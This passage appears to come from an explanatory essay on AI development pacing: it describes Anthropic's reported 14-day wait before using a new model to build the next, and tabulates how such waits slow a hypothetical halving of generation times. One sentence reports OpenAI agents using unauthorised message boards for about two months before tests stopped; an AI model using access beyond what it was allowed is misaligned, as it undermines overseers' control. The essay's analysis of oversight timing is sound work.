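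The proposed speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer must not use a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 and says the period may become longer. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps, but on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current.

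Two weeks is short compared with the time it now takes to develop a model, but a fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. If the next generation of a model took 180 days to build, and each later one took half as long as the one before, the tenth would take about eight hours. The halving is an extreme assumption, chosen to resemble Good's intelligence explosion.

| Wait before each generation | Time for ten generations |
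|---|---|
| None | 360 days |
| 14 days | 500 days |
| 60 days | 960 days |
| 90 days | 1,260 days |

Without a wait, the last five generations would arrive within 11 days. With a 14-day wait, they would take 81 days, giving people some time to test each model before it helps build another. Whether 14 days is enough depends on how long the tests take. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using unauthorised message boards before the company stopped the tests.

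The waiting period also applies only to new models. While it lasts, the developer can keep using the previous model for research and improve that model's scaffold and tools.
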